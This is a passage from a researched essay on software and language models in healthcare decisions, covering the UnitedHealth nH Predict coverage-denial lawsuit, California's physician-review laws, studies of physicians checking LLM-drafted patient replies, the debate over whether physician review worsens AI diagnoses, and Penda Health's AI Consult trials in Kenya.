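The best-known lawsuit over software in coverage decisions concerns patients who were still receiving care. Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. After a hospital stay, the plan may pay for rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides when to stop paying.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with some six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s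 Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

Lokken's estate and another family sued in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the program's "rigid and unrealistic predictions for recovery" overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses the company of wrongly ending or refusing coverage without reasonable standards for judging individual claims. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it could be disciplined. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an average, longer and shorter stays could cancel out, but staff would still have had a reason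 to keep stays close to the prediction.

Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reports the most quoted allegation, that the program has a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Those 20 appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some appeals may also have succeeded because of documents that the first reviewer never had.

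Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show the same gap, though patients appeal more often. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and that they won more than 80% of the appeals. These over 300,000 reversals show that physician sign-off often fails to stop denials that a second reviewer would overturn. Nobody re-examined the roughly 2.8 million denials that were not appealed.

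UnitedHealth denies the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that nH Predict is "not used to make coverage determinations" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). According to Optum, the program helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, while coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Humana, another insurer, faces a similar suit. Its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) states that physician medical directors make every denial individually and that Humana did not use nH Predict for these decisions.

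Both sides could be partly right. A care coordinator might plan a patient's discharge around the predicted date and send the case to a medical director when that date arrives. The physician may then read the record and make the decision, but the software has determined which patients come up for denial and when. To judge how much the prediction mattered, the court would need to know how often physicians extended coverage well beyond the predicted date, and what they looked at when they did not.

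### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two contract claims continue because a court can decide them without ruling on Medicare law. They concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. An insurer that had promised its members less might not have had to answer these claims.

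UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how the program works, whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. The company may withhold the source code and the underlying data. The order leaves open whether the program made coverage decisions, which the parties can argue later.

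The same order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth's staff and procedures may have contributed to the increase as well as its software.

The parties are now disputing damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were supposed to buy a claims review that they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has accepted. On 1 September 2026 a magistrate judge allowed it to add this defence and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to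 disclose their experts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the suit does not yet represent other members. The latest entry in Georgetown Law's list of major filings is another scheduling order, dated 18 September.

### What the rules require of the physician

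California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024. Senator Becker’s office, which speaks for the bill's author, presents it as a guarantee that "the human element will always determine quality medical treatments". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must decide, and must review and consider:

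- the recommendation of the provider who requested the care
- the patient's medical history, as applicable
- the patient's individual clinical circumstances

The Act applies to reviews before, during and after treatment, so a health plan could not defend a system like PxDx by saying that the patient had already had the test. It also forbids software from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients, so a decision could not rest only on a comparison with six million others. But California probably could not enforce the Act against Medicare Advantage plans, for much the same reason that Judge Tunheim dismissed the state-law claims.

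A plan must explain each denial in writing, with the criteria and clinical reasons, and give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and ask what the reviewer read. The plan must also describe its use of software in its written policies, periodically review the software's performance and let the state inspect it. But the section on health plans does not require a record of which documents the reviewer opened or for how long. It sets maximum times for a review, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, though no minimum, and it does not limit how many denials one physician may sign in a day.

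The section is clearer about the information a physician reviews than about the time she spends, but it is still incomplete. If software summarises a 200-page record and the physician reads only the summary, it is unclear whether she has reviewed the patient's history. The summary could omit the fact that would have justified the treatment.

Since 2024, federal regulations have required Medicare Advantage plans to consider the patient's own history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Plans must also have a physician or other professional with appropriate expertise review a denial before issuing it. The agency that runs Medicare has told plans that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. These regulations also set no minimum time per case, and they took effect too late to apply to Lokken. An Arizona law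 in force since July 2026 requires medical directors to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland already expected insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in each case when ProPublica asked its regulator about PxDx, and the regulator replied that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

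California's regulator can fine a health plan for each failure to comply and must check compliance during its periodic inspections. A wilful violation by a plan is a crime, according to the bill summary (California Legislature, 2025). But the Act does not require plans to publish how often they deny care or how often physicians overrule the software, so patients and researchers cannot use those figures to judge its effect. An inspector could start with the number of denials each physician signed and the hours she worked. Cigna already sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled and how fast.

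## Replies to patients drafted by language models

The physicians who signed Cigna's denials had never met the patients, and their employer saved money on each refusal. A family doctor who answers her own patient's message has better reasons to be careful, because she may know the patient, can open the record, and will have to deal with the consequences of bad advice. But a language model now often drafts her answer, and the clinic relies on her to catch the model's mistakes.

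Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical record. AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* describes a national analysis in which the average US patient wrote 0.99 messages a year in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that clinicians spend 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, more than a third of it outside working hours.

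### From the patient's message to the reply

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied Epic's drafting tool at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. One language model sorts each incoming message under general questions, test results, medication or paperwork. Each category has its own standing instructions and uses selected parts of the patient's record. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues give examples from NYU Langone Health in New York, where a question about laboratory results brings in the recent results and a refill request brings in the list of current medicines. A second model, GPT-4 in both hospitals, then writes the draft.

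The physician sees the patient's message and the draft together and chooses whether to start from the draft or write the reply from scratch. The Dutch hospital requires her to review any draft before sending it. If a relevant fact is in a part of the record that the software did not pass to the model, the draft cannot take account of it, and the physician has to think of it herself.

### Four planted errors

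Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well primary care physicians catch errors in such drafts. Their experiment, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, involved 20 physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each handled 18 simulated messages that came with drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts:

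- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two thirds of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (at most nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edited reply is therefore weak evidence that the physician checked the medical advice. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

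Physicians may take more care with real patients than with simulated ones. But they may be less alert in an ordinary clinic, where dangerous drafts are presumably much rarer than the experiment's four in 18. Every message in it came with a draft, so it can't show how many physicians would have overlooked the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

### Whose judgement the reply contains

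*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared replies that physicians wrote themselves with replies they edited from drafts. In 2023, six radiation oncologists answered questions from simulated cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. In 156 assessments of the drafts, the oncologists saw a risk of severe harm in 11 (7.1%) and of death in one (0.6%) if the draft were sent unedited. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the symptoms were, and errors of medical knowledge were less common.

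Those rates come from a 2023 model and from patients with cancer, whose symptoms are more often dangerous than most people's, so they are a poor guide to an average inbox today. The study's findings about editing will probably hold up longer. The oncologists' unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were similar in content to the drafts and significantly different from the same physicians' unaided replies. The drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell patients to come in, and more likely to explain how to look after themselves at home.

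The physicians' agreement with one another on clinical content rose from a kappa of 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them. Some of the disagreement without drafts may reflect brevity, since a 34-word reply omits many things that its author would have accepted. Chen and colleagues count the greater consistency as a possible benefit, but they also suspect that physicians adopted the model's assessment instead of giving their own. If so, agreement between two physicians who read the same draft is weak evidence that the advice is right, as is agreement from a second radiologist who has seen the first one's opinion.

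### Use and time in live clinics

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several in working clinics. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. Their reading and writing times did not change, but they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. In a deployment by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

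A larger study at NYU Langone followed 75 healthcare professionals for ten months. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that they chose the draft in 19.4% of cases, and that the median response took 331 seconds with a draft, compared with 355 from scratch. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. Suppose a clinician receives 100 messages, answers 20 and starts four of the answers from drafts. If each of those four saves her 24 seconds, she saves 96 seconds in total, but glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for one second takes just as long.

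Physicians in the Dutch hospital were more willing to try the drafts, starting from them in 58% of 919 replies. In most of those replies, however, almost none of the draft's wording survived. Only about a quarter of all replies shared a tenth or more of their words with the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues took the times from the portal's logs:

| How the physician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
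|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping under a tenth | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, keeping a tenth or more | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

These are medians, so the first two columns do not add up to the third. Physicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading, and the four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. They also chose when to use a draft, probably when the question was easy and the draft suited it, which would make the drafts look more helpful than they are.

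Better models may improve the results. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Two systems that the institution managed, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit their drafts less. The study did not measure editing time, and Cao and colleagues still consider human review necessary because the clinicians had occasional concerns about the recommendations.

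*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, estimated that the best models' drafts would cut clinicians' edits by 25–26%, compared with 24% for another clinician's reply used as a draft. By this measure, the best models already draft about as usefully as a colleague, and much of the remaining editing comes from differences between clinicians. The measure counts every departure from one clinician's reply as an edit, even if the draft's version was equally good. A physician in a live clinic might leave more of the draft alone, which would save time but let more errors through. The study did not test the drafts on live messages or measure anyone's time.

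### Checking a draft and checking a trainee's note

When a medical student writes up a patient, the attending can usually tell what the student asked and where she was unsure. If she writes "possible clot, please review," the attending knows where to look. A language model drafting a reply has not spoken to the patient, and its draft may sound as confident about a medical emergency as about a routine refill.

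Drafts also tend to give answers where a clinician would ask questions. In the Dartmouth data, 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms and 34% offered a medical assessment, such as an explanation of a test result. For small models without special training, 2% of drafts included questions about symptoms and 89% offered an assessment. When a draft offers an assessment instead of a question that would show information is missing, it suggests to the physician that there was enough information to make the assessment.

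Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong statement. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can find a misheard word on the page, but to spot an omission, according to the paper, she has to recognise what is absent. In Biro's experiment, every sentence of the stomach-bug draft could have been correct for a child with a stomach bug. To see what was wrong, a physician had to read the child's symptoms and think of diabetes, and only five of the 20 did.

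To catch such an error, the physician has to read the message, look up what matters in the record and decide what the patient should do, which is much the same work as answering without a draft. A draft can save her typing, but she has to read and correct it. She saves much more time if she accepts the draft's advice and checks only that it reads well, but that is also when errors of urgency get through. Clinicians report a lower workload even though they spend as much time as before. This could be because writing is easier, which is harmless, or because they think less about the patient, and none of the surveys can distinguish the two.

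Research on other clinical documents supports this. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomised pilot at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote discharge documents for simulated patients, either from scratch or by correcting drafts. Those with drafts finished each summary about a minute sooner, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, and they took longer over referrals. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey, found that clinicians verified an average of 70% of AI-drafted content. Those who trusted the software more checked less, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. According to the survey, however, experienced users may be concentrating on the passages most likely to be wrong.

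### Attempts to make checking easier

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of answering patients in a study with nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions about cataract surgery. The ophthalmologists wrote replies from scratch, edited the model's drafts by hand, or told the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors, so someone still has to check the revised reply.

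Links from each statement to the record would help a physician verify a drug name or a test result, and highlighting could point her to statements the model marked as uncertain. Neither would reveal that a draft omitted ketoacidosis, because there would be no sentence to link or highlight. Physicians might also read unmarked passages less carefully, as some radiologists seem to have done with unmarked mammograms.

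Training the model to ask questions looks like a more promising way to address omissions. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models on 144,000 past exchanges between patients and clinicians, the share of drafts that asked about symptoms stayed at 2%. When they instead trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, built around elements of a good reply such as questions about symptoms, the share rose to 29%, close to the clinicians' 36%. The models may still ask the wrong question, and a patient with a blood clot needs a phone call more than a written question.

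Clinics could also change when the draft appears. The NYU researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages that are likely to benefit, which would at least spare clinicians from reading drafts they won't use. Since so many of the harmful drafts in Chen's study misjudged urgency, a clinic could also have the physician record how soon the patient needs care before she sees the draft. This would take a few seconds per message and keep her judgment of urgency independent of the draft. It would be worth comparing this with the usual arrangement, using drafts with planted errors as Biro and colleagues did.

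### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must state in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. But the law's text, as quoted by Future of Privacy Forum (2024), exempts messages that a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed". All the replies described above would normally be exempt.

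The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each message, because they can then leave out the notice. They may well want to. In an experiment by Cavalier and colleagues, summarised by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 people preferred AI-drafted replies to physicians' own, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had been involved. However, a review qualifies for the exemption even if it misses errors. A physician who read the stomach-bug draft and sent it unchanged could still claim the exemption, and the parents would then have no notice to make them doubt the advice or call the clinic. A legal commentary on LexBlog warns that review could become a rubber stamp and that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

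The case for the exemption is reasonable. A physician who sends a message adopts it as her own and is accountable for it, whether she started from a template, a nurse's notes or a model's draft. If every reply carried a notice, patients would probably stop reading the notices. But this argument assumes that she really checks the draft, and the experiments with drafts give reason to doubt that physicians always do.

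The law also does little to check whether physicians read the drafts. It lists no specific penalties, according to the law firm Duane Morris, and the state's medical boards handle violations by physicians. A board could start an investigation with the portal's logs, which can show when a physician opened a message, began the reply and sent it. A message of 80 words and a draft of 50 take about half a minute to read at 240 words a minute, so a much shorter interval between opening the message and sending the reply would suggest that the physician had not read both in full.

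## Diagnostic advice: physicians with AI against AI alone

A physician who rejects a language model's diagnosis may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Clinics usually keep a physician between the software and the patient because they assume that a second look can only help. That would be true if physicians overruled software only when it was wrong, even if they missed errors, as most did in Biro's experiment. In August 2026, four authors argued in a leading medical journal that physician review will soon do more harm than good in much of medicine.

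### The essay and its critics

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote an article in JAMA with his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. Khosla Ventures reproduces the opening in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* The four argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they write, having humans in or on the loop "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some of this work by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI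 collaboration?* (2026).

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the question. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) discloses that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Vinod Khosla's follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, acknowledges the investment in his son's company, where doctors supervise AI assistants, and calls for experiments that put AI in control.

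The essay contradicts the position of the main US medical societies. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists physicians, and the American College of Physicians wants it limited to a supporting role. The essay also names Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

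Wachter and Emanuel disagree less than this suggests, and with Alon Bergman they have proposed a way to license AI systems as practitioners. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Wachter accepts that human involvement sometimes makes the result worse, but he thinks patients will still need someone to explain a grave prognosis or guide them to the right choice. He compares physicians to doormen in luxury buildings, who still take in parcels and listen to complaints even though automatic doors seemed to doom their jobs. This is a reason to keep physicians, but it does not show that they should check every diagnosis.

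### When a check adds errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and a physician reviews every answer. She catches and corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Take a physician who catches 40% of errors and overturns 3% of correct answers. Over 10,000 cases, the result depends on how good the software is:

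| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |

The physician is equally careful in both rows. With the better system, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake, so her review adds more errors than it removes. The two balance when the system's error rate is *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 7%.

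Emanuel made the same argument in an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), using the example of a system that is right 99.9% of the time. Such a system would make 10 errors in 10,000 cases. If a physician corrected four of them but overturned more than four of the 9,990 correct answers, the total number of errors would rise.

The formula also shows a gap in the essay's argument. If a physician working alone would be wrong in 30% of cases, a system with an error rate of 20% is better than she is, yet her review still lowers the system's error rate to 14.4%. The arithmetic therefore does not prove that review becomes harmful as soon as AI overtakes physicians. Whether it does depends on how well physicians choose which answers to overturn, which only experiments can show.

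The calculation simplifies by counting all errors as equally harmful. A physician who overrules the software out of caution may only add an unnecessary test, while an error she catches may be a missed heart attack. In the second row, review would be worthwhile if the errors she caught were on average one and a half times as harmful as those she added. The calculation also assumes that she replaces each wrong answer with the right one and that her time costs nothing.

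It also keeps *d* and *f* fixed while the software improves. In practice, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *d*, or the physician may come to trust the system and overrule it less often, which would lower both.

Finally, the physician could review only the cases the system identifies as doubtful. Suppose the system with a 5% error rate flags a tenth of its cases, and these contain half of its errors. In those 1,000 cases, she would catch 100 of 250 errors and introduce about 23 new ones. Total errors would fall from 500 to about 423, whereas reviewing every case raised them to 585.

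### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

The essay relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored on different scales, the paper expressed differences in performance between these conditions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

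People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervising physician does.

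One of the experiments shows why the results differ so much. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs, so its error rate *e* was the same in both tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time about the reviews and 81% about the birds. With the AI's help they reached 69% and 90%. Compared with the AI alone, human review therefore added a net four errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed 17 per 100 bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

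That explanation is plausible for physicians too, but most of the evidence comes from people who aren't physicians. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics, while many of the others tested students or people recruited online. The results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. Nearly all the AI systems predated modern language models.

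*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update from the same researchers, deals with the last problem by covering only generative AI and drawing on 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

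Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That fits the example in which the physician reviews only doubtful cases. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

Purely clinical evidence reflects less badly on physicians. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, apparently describing the same review, reports that clinicians scored seven percentage points higher with AI than without it, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. If adding a physician does not improve accuracy, review is a questionable use of her time, but the essay makes the stronger claim that she lowers accuracy.

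### How often physicians overrule the right answers

Experiments with planted errors come closest to measuring *d* and *f*. Physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of the errors in drafted replies, which is their *d*. At that rate, review of a diagnostic system with a 5% error rate would help only if physicians overturned fewer than one in 57 correct answers.

In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists chose the right category in 45.5% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, and departed from 17.7% of the correct suggestions. By the formula, these rates mean they would improve a system only if it was wrong in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists the threshold was about 51%, so they would have made almost any useful system worse. The thresholds are probably lower in real screening, because the experiment counted even a neighbouring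 category as an error. Still, the experiment shows that *f* can be much larger than the 3% in the example.

Physicians can overrule correct advice because of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People with this aversion distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. About 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to the JAMA article as reported by Medical Economics.

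Supervision depends on distinguishing good advice from bad, so telling physicians to be more sceptical would not necessarily help. A more sceptical reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more correct answers. Someone who overruled the software at random would have equal *d* and *f*, and would improve only a system that was wrong more than half the time.

### GPT-4 and the physicians who could consult it

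The best-known medical result in this debate is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. All could use conventional resources, and each had an hour for up to six cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

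The JAMA paper cites the gap between 92% and 76% as evidence that physicians hold AI back. But these physicians were not supervising GPT-4. They chose whether to ask it anything and what to ask, and nobody gave them its finished answer to approve or reject. Some may have asked poor questions or clung to their first impression, but Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that the scoring gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does at length and a hurried physician may not.

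A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what to do next for the patients in five written cases. GPT-4 did help in this trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that it raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes to each case. Whether physicians benefit from a model evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on how much time they spend with it.

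Newer models have done well on their own. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's o1-preview the triage notes of 76 real emergency patients. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, and two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%. In another study, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who worked on 302 of them.

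None of these comparisons had a physician review the model's answers, so they give *e* but not *d* or *f*. The model's error rates of 33% and 40% are far above the 7% at which review stopped helping in the example. On such difficult cases, however, a physician would probably catch fewer of the model's errors than the 40% in the example and spoil more of its correct answers than the 3%, because internists list the right diagnosis first in only one case out of six, while the model does so in three out of five.

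The essay also treats older studies inconsistently. According to epocrates, it dismisses an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet its own case relies on GPT-4 and a meta-analysis of still older systems. Emanuel agrees that researchers have done too few studies in real clinics, and blames the lack of a system for regulating autonomous AI, assigning liability for it and paying for it. Eric Topol, the cardiologist and AI researcher, called the essay's claim "unproven" for lack of such studies.

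A model that diagnoses well from a written case summary may do worse when a patient has to supply the facts. TecnoAndroid reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, pointed to a February 2026 paper in *Nature* in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his prediction concerned the next four years. Another physician, Prasad, considers the essay's central claim "absolutely possible" and is surprised that anyone would disagree.

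### Kenya: software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on far more patients than any of these experiments. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship. Two of its leaders, Korom and Kiptinness, wrote in *Primary care in Kenya* (2022) that with such a tool, the computer and the clinician together must produce a better outcome for the patient than the clinician alone.

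In Penda's system, AI Consult, the software checks the clinician's work, which reverses the usual roles. When a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews what she has written and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks advice that she can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

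Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinical officers at random. A panel of 108 physicians then read the records of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and looked for errors that mattered clinically. The reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period imply roughly these error rates:

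| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool did not achieve this by itself. In the first month, officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as colleagues for whom the software ran silently, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users as coaches and told each officer how often she left warnings unresolved, compared with her peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested the opposite effect, deskilling,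 but nobody tested Penda's officers with the tool switched off.

The panel saw only the written record, however. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed on whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), about as much as in ordinary peer review. Inconsistent ratings would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so they cannot easily explain the result. The longer notes written by officers with AI Consult are a more serious problem, because the same decision may look better justified in a fuller note. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the writing.

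In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult with chest pain. The clinician did not have the tool, and the software produced several red warnings in the background without displaying them. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The software recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning, because red warnings did not yet display reliably.

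### The randomised trial of treatment failure

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

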